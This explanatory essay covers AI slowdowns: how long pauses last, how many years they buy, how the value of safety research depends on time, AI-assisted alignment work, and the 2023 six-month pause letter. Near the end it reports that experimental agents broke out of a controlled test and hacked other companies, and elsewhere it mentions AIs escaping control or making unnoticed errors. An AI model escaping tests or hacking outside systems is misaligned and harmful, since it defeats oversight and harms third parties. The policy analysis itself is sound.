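# How long AI slowdowns might last, and how the value of safety research changes with the years they buy

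## Slowdowns, end conditions and slow research

An AI slowdown is any deliberate measure that makes frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, advance more slowly than it otherwise would. A company can slow down alone, a government can force its companies to, and rival governments can agree to slow down together. A pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops a stated activity, such as training larger models, and a halt stops it with no fixed end date. In 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks. The signatories of a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has called on the industry to pace frontier development. Others argue for slowdowns of ten years, or for bans that could last decades.

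### Why anyone would slow down

Safety research takes time, and AI companies may not wait for it. If they build systems that could escape human control before anyone knows how to keep such systems safe, the research will come too late. This is most worrying for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, because people might not get a chance to correct a mistake.

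In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes every AI developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, for instance through better control over an AI system's motivations or tighter limits on what the system can do. Capability restraint holds the frontier back until the range has grown. Developers also need risk evaluation to find out where the frontier and the range lie. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, where the explorers have a heat-lamp to melt the slime (safety progress) and a weak flashlight to find it (risk evaluation), and must be able to stand still while the lamp works (capability restraint). He grants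 that a single scale of capability is a simplification, but the model is still useful because it implies that a slowdown is valuable mainly for the work people do during it.

In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes there for himself, argues that even a perfectly run slowdown postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence. In the meantime, people go on dying and civilisation stays exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. He puts the background death rate at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Assuming safe superintelligence would remove both dangers entirely, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) by about 1 percentage point, counting present lives, or about 0.1 points, counting the survival of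 civilisation. Carlsmith thinks the early years of a slowdown would easily meet that threshold and that later decades might not. The argument is weakest on how much a year of research improves safety, where he has an intuition that the easiest gains come first but no measurement. He worries more about the political risks. A body strong enough to enforce a slowdown worldwide could concentrate power dangerously, and democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states.

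Carlsmith doubts the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and eventually 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to race has good reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, so much depends on what each side believes about the other. The example fails if one government does not take the danger seriously, since that government will race regardless.

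### What stops, for how long, and what ends it

Proposals for slowing AI differ most visibly in what they stop. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes three designs in a 2026 podcast episode. In the first, companies slow down voluntarily. In the second, a regulator sets safety checkpoints. Development continues until a model shows a dangerous capability, such as skilled hacking, and the company must then prove that it can control that model before building a stronger one. In the third, a government imposes a speed limit by capping the computing power used to train any single model and raising the cap slowly over the years. All three designs leave today's chatbots in use.

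*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a ban. Its draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that favours a halt, would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Such research has historically cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, so a limit on computation alone would become less effective over time.

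How long a slowdown lasts is separate from its end condition, which is whatever lifts it. The simplest end condition is a date. Under safety checkpoints it is a safety criterion, so the delay could be a day or several years, depending on how soon the company can meet it. Scher and colleagues would lift their ban once alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, had a years-long record of solving its problems and experts agreed that the methods worked for superintelligence. They expect this could take decades. In other cases, some body decides when to end the slowdown. A council, led at first by the United States and China, would govern the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. A slowdown can also break down because a party walks out or a secret project gets too close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have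 to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

Carlsmith wants people designing a slowdown to think about "green-lighting", the permission to continue, as well as about stopping. He prefers a new test at each level of capability to one long pause in which researchers try to solve the problem for good. At each level, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Within one country, this resembles how regulators certify aircraft. It is harder between rivals, because an American safety case might reveal how the system works, and the American government would assume that Chinese staff at an international assessor would pass the secrets home. Those secrets could then help the covert projects that the agreement is meant to prevent, which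 would shorten the slowdown. Carlsmith has no full solution, but he mentions AI-assisted verification and more neutral assessors as possibilities.

### Nominal length and years bought

The nominal length of a slowdown is how long the measure lasts. The years bought are how much later dangerous AI arrives because of it. An invented case shows how much the two can differ. Firm A is 24 months away from building a dangerous system, and firm B, its only rival, is 30 months away. Someone proposes a 24-month pause.

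| Who pauses for 24 months | First dangerous system arrives after | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 months | None |
| A alone | 30 months, at B | 6 months |
| A and B, with faster progress afterwards | 39 months | 15 months |
| A and B, with the old pace afterwards | 48 months | 24 months |

When A pauses alone, B carries on and overtakes it, so the pause gains no more time than A's lead time, which is how far ahead A is and so how long it can slow down alone without losing first place. Carlsmith calls using up a lead in this way "burning a lead". The third row adds an overhang, meaning that unused chips and methods pile up during the pause. Once the pause ends, A needs only 15 months for work that would otherwise have taken 24.

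In the real race, Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries with no enforcement elsewhere might buy a couple of years. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a lead can last longer than its size suggests, because a follower learns partly by copying the leader and has less and less left to copy once the leader stops. In his model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. The mechanism is plausible, but the 12-month figure should carry little weight as a forecast, because Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rate of copying to match them.

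Growth in computing power has the opposite effect. Gan assumes that each side's computing power doubles every six months and keeps growing during a pause that both sides observe. A follower that secretly broke the agreement at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, but only 5.7 months if it waited until month 24. The leader would then have about half as long to react, even though the agreement and the capability gap had not changed.

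Better methods also limit how long a slowdown can last. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident of holding off the most dangerous systems for a few years, perhaps a fair bit longer, but he is much less hopeful about holding them off for decades.

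A slowdown may still be too short for the research it needs to allow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a leader that must pause early, learn enough to make its later systems safe, and resume before its lead runs out. In the paper's example, the lead allows 12 months. To keep the later risk below a set ceiling, an immediate pause would need 17.2 months of safety learning under one set of assumptions about how such research reduces risk, and 35.5 months under another.

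### How long different kinds of research take

More people and money speed up some research, but some needs serial time, which extra staff can't shorten because each step can't start until the one before is finished. The time spans below are estimates, and a few are hardly more than guesses.

Tests and safeguards take weeks to months, because engineers can run existing tests on a finished model, or tighten the security around it, within an ordinary development schedule. The estimate of weeks is based on one case. OpenAI paused for a few weeks and spent the time on security and further safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours. Developing a better test can take much longer.

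Empirical alignment (experiments on existing models to find training methods that make them behave as intended) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) plausibly need months to years. This is a working assumption with only indirect support. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a slowdown to be the most valuable for alignment research. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might cut the risk substantially but might still be too short.

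Theoretical work probably needs many years. It includes the theory of agents, which tries to define mathematically what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, and the search for formal guarantees, which are proofs that a system will not behave in certain ways. These are long-horizon agendas, lines of safety research that their own supporters expect to take many years to become useful. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038. Ord wants governments to guard against a much earlier arrival and also to back technical approaches that may take many years. His recommendation is about such approaches in general and doesn't include an estimate of how long any one agenda would take.

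The longest estimates are for human cognitive enhancement, which aims to produce people clever enough to solve alignment where today's researchers cannot. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal at many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, a level about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Carlsmith expects any route through biological brains to take more than a decade, since scientists must make the method work, produce the enhanced people, and then wait for those people to do the research. Similarly, a reader's comment under *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that a child born today with enhanced abilities would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, and more funding would not make the child grow up faster.

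A different route is whole brain emulation, a working copy of a particular human brain in a computer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it at "likely a few decades away". The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that very advanced AI could shorten that to six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more realistically to over a year. Money can speed up the scanning: scanning a human brain in one year would take some 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in one month would take twelve times as many. Other steps need serial time. The chemical preparation takes several weeks whatever anyone spends, and because the scan destroys the brain, researchers would want to prove the method on mice before they tried it on a person. These are back-of-the-envelope figures, which the author worked out with much help from an AI model.

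That memo complicates the spans above, most of which assume that humans do the research. Carlsmith puts much of his hope in AI systems doing it instead, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. The handoff is the point at which people let AI systems take over the work of making later AI systems safe. Scher and colleagues would not rely on it, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem and may not be trustworthy. Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda has some value, because people could direct later AI researchers to continue it, and without it they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If he is right, a slowdown too short to finish a theory could still be long enough to leave a usable start. People also can't simply put slow work off until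 they know how much time they have. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that some work that matters only if powerful AI comes late still has to begin now.

Any proposed slowdown therefore raises two questions. How many calendar years would it last, and how much extra time would it give researchers? And how much would each further year help each kind of research? A fourth year adds little for a team that needed three months to run its tests, but it could be the year in which an interpretability method starts to work. For a programme that depends on children growing up, a fourth year helps only if about twenty more follow, or if somebody else can use what the programme has learned by then.

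## How the value of research depends on the years it gets

If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each added year of a slowdown helps a little less than the one before, and even a short pause is worth having. But some work, such as a proof that a system is safe, is useful only once it is complete. In that case, extra time helps only if it lets somebody finish, so a short pause may be wasted.

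### Diminishing returns and thresholds

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studied how to set research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed that the two pictures are compatible. He assumes that solving a research problem takes D units of work and that any smaller amount achieves nothing. Nobody knows D beforehand, often not even to within a factor of ten. He suggests spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between x, the least work that could plausibly be enough, and y, the most that could plausibly be necessary. The chance that z units of work will solve the problem is then log(z/x) / log(y/x).

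As an invented example, suppose a problem would take a team of fixed size between one and 100 years to solve. The team's chance of success is 24% after three years, 39% after six and 54% after twelve. Each doubling of the time adds 15 percentage points, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the team has worked for three years without success, its chance of succeeding in the next year is about 8%. After twelve years without success, that chance falls to about 4%. People who don't know where the problem's threshold lies should therefore expect diminishing returns, even though the threshold itself is sharp.

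The formula fails when people know more about a project than it assumes. Some projects are of unknown difficulty but include a long stage of predictable length, and Cotton-Barratt notes that the chance of finishing is zero until that stage is over. Human cognitive enhancement is one example, because it has to wait for children to grow up.

If the problems in a research field vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, Cotton-Barratt expects each doubling of the total work to bring the same benefit. He points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, which fits this pattern, although he grants that approvals may have slowed for other reasons. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate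 contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones. Alignment is a young field, so the later years of a slowdown may lose value more slowly than they would under a logarithmic pattern.

The size of the workforce matters too. When a field with logarithmic returns grows exponentially, its progress is linear in time, so the fourth year of a slowdown is worth about as much as the first. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of AI safety's staff and money, at 10–25% a year. No field can grow that fast for ever, but two slowdowns of equal length would differ in value if the number of safety researchers stayed fixed in one and doubled every few years in the other.

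### Serial and parallel work

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the most important part of alignment takes a minimum number of years, however many people work on it. In *A note about differential technological development*, he supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people could work on them at once, but adding more people would not speed up any piece, so the whole project takes at least 25 years.

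Soares uses this to argue against researchers who advance AI capabilities and say they advance alignment even more. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years makes the project fail, even if those researchers complete all 900 person-years of parallel work. The model also implies that if powerful AI is 20 years away, a pause must add five years for the project to succeed, and one that adds only four achieves nothing.

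He doesn't believe the real numbers are that tidy. He expects long serial steps because of how past breakthroughs happened. He thinks it would be hard to get something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without someone withdrawing for years to rework the basic concepts. Sometimes a field even needs a new generation that grows up with the flawed concepts and is young enough to replace them. Work that needs a theory of minds or of optimisation would be the most serial, and observing how existing AI systems behave would be the most parallel. Much current alignment research falls somewhere in between.

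Readers of *A note about differential technological development* objected that nearly all of these examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering goes much faster with more people, as it has in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody can say even in principle what a solution would involve. Another reader thought humanity might manage without a full theory. If researchers have practical methods good enough for today's systems, they can use those systems to help work out how to make the next ones safe, and so on, provided safety stays ahead at each step. Historical examples can't show whether this step-by-step approach would still work for superintelligence, and whether alignment needs decades of serial time depends largely on the answer.

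On a middle view, extra time is very valuable, but there is no threshold it has to reach. One commenter looks at the interval between people understanding roughly how to build human-level AI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guesses that each doubling of it is worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. On that guess, a two-year pause that stretched the interval from three years to five would be worth about 0.4–0.7%. Another commenter rejects this measure because he expects people to build superintelligence before they understand it.

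### Which work to do first

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord asked when people should work on a risk if they have decades to prepare. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less people know about the form it will take, so early researchers may work on the wrong problem, or on one that later tools would have made easy. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

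Other work is better done early. It helps to correct a wrong direction before many people have followed it, and to learn skills while there is time left to use them. An hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of labour later. Research with many stages that must be done in sequence also needs an early start, but Ord trusts this argument less than his others. The examples he knew from business suggested that a lead of a couple of years is usually enough, far less than Soares's 25 years.

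Cotton-Barratt (2015) noted in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that AI might come early and that nobody could then go back and prepare for it, which is a reason to do more direct research now. With logarithmic returns, the value of a little extra work is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will do before they need the solution, which is small if AI comes early. He asked colleagues for rough estimates. Their median answers were that AI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the following 50, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these numbers makes extra work on early AI about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI. But when he assumed instead that work today attracts more work tomorrow, work on later AI was 1.5 times as valuable. Colleagues'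 answers varied so much that swapping one person's for another's could reverse the result.

The 1/x rule also applies to pauses. With a workforce of constant size, two extra years are worth about five times as much to a field that had three years left as to one that had 20. By Ord's argument, it also matters when people learn how long a pause will be. Training new researchers makes little sense in a six-month pause, which would end before they were useful. In a ten-year pause, recruiting and training in the first two years could add several times as much work as it displaced. Researchers can plan for ten years if governments agree to ten years at the outset, but if governments get there by extending a two-year pause four times, each time at the last minute, researchers will probably have spent the decade on two-year projects.

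### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Powerful AI will arrive in three years unless there is a pause, and a pause buys as many years as its nominal length. Two research agendas start today. Each has the same value if it finishes before powerful AI arrives, and no value otherwise.

One research agenda needs a median of ten years and the other a median of two. The time each needs is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so an agenda is as likely to take less than half its median time as more than double. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median. An agenda with median m finishes within t years with probability Φ(ln(t/m)/0.8), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

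| Pause | Years available | Ten-year agenda finishes in time | Gain from pause | Two-year agenda finishes in time | Gain from pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.07 | – | 0.69 | – |
| Six months | 3.5 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Two years | 5 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Five years | 8 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Ten years | 13 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

(Some gains differ slightly from the rounded chances because the rounding came last.)

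A pause shorter than about three years and eight months helps the short agenda more than the long one. At that length both agendas gain 0.24, and a longer pause helps the long agenda more. The short agenda gains almost nothing from the extra time because it has very probably finished already.

People deciding whether to extend an existing pause should instead compare what the next month would add. On that measure, the long agenda overtakes the short one after only a year and a half. An extra year is worth about 5 percentage points to the long agenda at the start of the pause and nearly 7 after a little over two years, when the value of further time begins to fall. For the short agenda, each added month is worth less than the one before.

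This comparison depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the agendas are equally valuable. A finished theory might be worth several times as much as a finished set of tests if it would protect people against far stronger systems. If it were worth more than about 2.2 times as much, even a six-month pause would do more good through the long agenda than through the short one.

The other is the spread. A spread of 0.8 means that people have a fair idea of how long an agenda will take, with about 85% of the probability inside a single factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt reserves his formula for problems where no factor of ten contains more than 30%. Meeting that condition would take a spread of about 3, and a two-year pause would then add about 0.065 to either agenda's chance of success, so the difference between them nearly disappears. Matching research to the length of a pause makes sense only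 if somebody can estimate how long the research will take, and such estimates are very rough for the most theoretical agendas.

### Why the average length is not enough

Suppose one proposal guarantees a two-year pause, while another has a 20% chance of producing a ten-year pause and an 80% chance of producing none. The average pause is two years under both proposals, but they are not equally useful.

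| Agenda | Gain from a certain two years | Gain from a 20% chance of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year median | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Ten-year median | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 25-year median | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The short agenda loses two-thirds of its gain under the gamble, because it gets most of a pause's benefit in the first two years, and the gamble usually doesn't provide those years. The ten-year agenda loses very little. An agenda with a 25-year median does better under the gamble, since two years are almost useless to it and ten give it a real chance.

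For a given average length, uncertainty about how long a slowdown will last lowers the expected value of research if each added year is worth less than the one before, and raises it if each is worth more. So knowing that a treaty would last "about five years on average" isn't enough to estimate how much research it would make possible. That also depends on how likely the treaty is to collapse in the first year and how likely it is to survive for ten. Researchers have to choose their projects before they know how long they will have, and a team that prepares for ten years and gets six months may produce few useful results.

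### Adding AI labour

The discussion so far has treated a year of pause as a year of human research. If AI systems do most of the work, a year could produce far more research, but the fastest systems may also be the most dangerous to use. The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa gives an example with illustrative figures, in which one generation of AI speeds up safety research tenfold and carries a 0.2% risk of existential catastrophe for each year of use. The next generation speeds it up twentyfold with a 1% risk per year, and the one after that fortyfold with a 5% risk per year. In the table below, a research-year is the amount of work that people would do in a year without AI, and the last two columns are based on safety needing 40 research-years.

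| Speed of research | Risk per year | Research-years per percentage point of risk | Time for 40 research-years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.2% | 50 | 4 years | 0.8 points |
| 20 times | 1% | 20 | 2 years | 2 points |
| 40 times | 5% | 8 | 1 year | 5 points |

The weakest system can do the research with by far the least risk, but it takes four times as long as the strongest. This suggests stopping early, at the first systems that help substantially, if the slowdown can last for years and waiting does little harm in itself. A short slowdown may have to come later, when stronger systems are available.

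Suppose the ten-year agenda from the worked example gets a pause of only one year, and AI speeds up every part of the work. The tenfold system adds ten research-years and raises the chance of finishing from 0.07 to 0.63, as much as an ordinary ten-year pause would. The fortyfold system raises it to 0.97, but adds 4.8 percentage points of risk compared with the tenfold system. The extra risk is worth taking only if finishing the agenda would cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 14 percentage points. The weaker system can therefore be the wrong choice when the pause is too short, even if it gives far more research for each point of risk.

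Kwa made up these figures to illustrate the problem, and they assume that AI becomes very useful before it becomes very dangerous. If dangerous systems come first, the table's top row would not apply, and people would have to pause before AI could help much. Kwa thinks this unlikely, because AI systems' research skills, such as mathematics and programming, have so far improved faster than their behaviour has worsened, though he admits that good tests of alignment are lacking. Someone who expects alignment to fail whatever people do would ignore the table and value a pause only for the years of life it gives everyone, so three years would be worth three times as much as one.

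There is some evidence that AI can already do part of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce known faults such as deception and flattery. Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who each had at most eight hours and proposed a single idea, while the agents could keep improving their benchmark scores. The tasks also had clear measures of success.

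Much alignment research has no such measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks people can't easily check, AIs doing research would make systematic errors that nobody notices, even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. Copies of one model have the same training, so a thousand of them may all make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another. If so, 40 AI research-years on a hard conceptual question could be worth much less than 40 human ones, and people would have to spend part of the pause checking the AIs' work.

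### Research that more workers cannot speed up

Economists often describe research with a formula in which the growth rate of technology is αS^λA^(−β), where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, ten times as many researchers would make progress about three times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this formula to estimate how much AIs doing research could accelerate progress.

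Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that such formulas set no limit on how fast progress can go with enough researchers. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. AI research has the same problem. Some computations in any training run have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips let people run more experiments at once without shortening any of them. A million AI researchers would also need a million useful things to do. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

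The ceiling can rise. Faster chips shorten experiments, better simulators let people run tests in parallel that they once ran in sequence, and AI researchers that share code and memory should be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to see when additional agents stop helping.

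*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) estimates the limit using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share s of a job can't go any faster and the rest goes k times faster, the whole job goes 1/(s + (1 − s)/k) times faster. If 10% of research consists of insights that have to come one after another, no amount of AI labour can speed up the whole more than tenfold. The paper notes that this agrees with Dario Amodei's estimate that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years, though it fits only the ten-year end, since five years would require a share of 5% or less. The 10% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual share.

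Even a share that small would change the choice between Kwa's systems, unless his speeds already allow for it. The tenfold system would speed up research 5.3 times, the twentyfold system 6.9 times and the fortyfold system 8.2 times. Going from the weakest to the strongest would multiply the yearly risk by 25 but produce only about 55% more research. In the one-year pause described above, the strongest system would be worth using only if finishing the ten-year agenda cut the risk of catastrophe by about 32 percentage points, up from 14. So the more serial the work is, the stronger the case for an early, long pause with weaker AI. But smarter AI might reach the insights sooner, which Amdahl's law ignores because it assumes the serial part takes a fixed amount of time.

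### What unfinished work is worth

The worked example assigned no value to unfinished research, although Nesov thinks AI researchers could continue it. In a comment on his essay, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that this helps only if someone puts AI to work on it. Agendas that the leaders of AI companies don't respect may never get AI labour, so people who work on them should spend some time making the case for them. John Wentworth replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models. That works only if companies keep selling access to their best systems and enough computing power is left for outsiders.

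Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepts that half-finished work has some value but guesses that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Theory also takes time away from work on present systems, and a flawed theory could send the AI researchers in the wrong direction.

The value of a short pause depends heavily on how much credit unfinished work gets. Suppose that an agenda which is 40% complete when powerful AI arrives is worth 40% of a finished one. In the worked example, the ten-year agenda then gains 0.05 from a six-month pause and 0.18 from a two-year pause, while the two-year agenda gains 0.03 and 0.07. The long agenda gains more at every pause length, so the flip at three years and eight months disappears. If unfinished work gets only a tenth of that credit, which is one way to read Charbel-Raphaël's guess, the short agenda again gains more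 from both pauses. For a two-year pause, the two agendas gain the same amount when unfinished work gets about a third of the proportional credit.

Giving this kind of credit assumes that later researchers benefit more from an agenda the further it has progressed. If a rough sketch of the problem would help them nearly as much as a partly developed theory, a pause adds much less value, because people could have written the sketch without a pause.

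## The six-month pause letter of 2023

The best-known proposal for a short pause is an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published it on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No pause followed, but the letter and the arguments about it are useful for working out what six months could achieve.

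### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. Companies could continue other research and keep selling their existing models. The letter doesn't define "more powerful", but *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests limiting the computation used in a training run.

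The letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all the main developers, but the institute didn't say who would verify it. Independent outside experts would audit the safety rules that companies wrote during the pause, not the pause itself. If companies didn't quickly agree to stop, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

The pause was mainly meant to give companies and independent experts time to agree on shared protocols for developing advanced AI, strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also try to make existing models more accurate and easier to interpret. Meanwhile, they would help governments set up regulators, track large stocks of computing power and make companies liable for harm.

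Six months was only a minimum, so it is unclear what would have ended the pause. A company could have resumed training in late September 2023 if it read the letter as asking for a fixed six-month pause, but it might still be paused today if it waited for protocols good enough to make AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

### What happened

No company stopped. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, wrote a year later that AI companies had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*). Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, and he blamed a "race to the bottom". He still counted it a success because it made people take the dangers seriously. By then he wanted a pause that would last until companies met agreed safety standards, with no fixed end date, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor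 behind famous AI pause letter*. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) likewise judged that the organisers had failed to get a six-month pause but might be winning over public opinion in the longer term. It is hard to tell how much of the change in opinion was due to the letter, since ChatGPT was only a few months old when the letter appeared and was alarming people by itself.

Some critics thought the letter was too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign and demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium.

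Company leaders have since become more open to the idea. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, because they think no adequate tools exist, but they did not yet call for a slowdown itself. If they are right, nobody could have properly verified a pause in 2023, although that year's letter called for a verifiable one.

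### What six months could have finished

Even if every company had stopped on the day the letter came out, the pause might have delayed very little. Many people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and the proposed pause did not cover that preparation.

Six months would still have given safety researchers time to run more tests on a finished model and agree on a first set of rules for testing the next one. The institute's own precedent, the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, supports this. Biologists stopped certain experiments in July 1974 and agreed on strict guidelines about seven months later, in February 1975. But they already knew how to keep microbes inside a laboratory, so they mostly had to decide which precautions each experiment needed. AI developers in 2023 had no comparable set of precautions for systems much stronger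 than GPT-4.

The Future of Life Institute admitted that creating new institutions "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". When the six months were up, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a signatory, complained in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no new laws had passed. Aguirre's list of progress after a year includes a US executive order on sharing safety-test results, a summit in Britain where 28 countries signed a declaration, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. All three came after the six months ended in September 2023. A real pause might have made governments act faster, or it might have convinced them that the matter was no longer urgent.

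Six months was also too short for the security work. In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that information security was inadequate and could not be fixed quickly. The least realistic goal was making AI systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Marcus pointed out that after six months nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up, let alone to guarantee that they would behave ethically. In the previous section's worked example, a six-month pause raised each agenda's chance of finishing in time by only a few percentage points.

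A six-month pause might have produced a decent testing protocol, but it would not have produced a way to make much stronger systems safe, and the institute probably didn't expect it to. The FAQs describe the pause as a way to build political will for the longer work, which makes sense only if somebody then extends the pause or replaces it.

### Simple, surgical and regulatory pauses

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Every participant thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Scott Alexander summed up the debate in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought the letter was a compromise that nobody really supported, though people with quite different aims had been willing to sign it.

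Alexander calls the letter's proposal a simple pause, in which companies stop now and start again on a fixed date. Researchers get some extra time, but companies that care about safety are the most likely to obey, so the careless ones gain on them. The institute had answered a similar worry by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That reply is somewhat reassuring about a single short pause, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes to extend the pause.

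A surgical pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts about as long as the leader's lead over its rivals. If Western companies were about to build dangerous AI and China was two years behind, the Western companies would pause for slightly less than two years. A leading company could pause alone by using its lead, but an agreement with its rivals would allow a longer pause.

The case for waiting to pause is that safety researchers learn more from stronger models. In *Cruxes for overhang*, written for AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that when dangerous systems are closer, people will know better what they look like, and governments may be readier to act. Events since 2023 give this some support. Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* reported that in July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked into other companies. Researchers who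 spent a 2023 pause working on GPT-4 could not have studied those agents.

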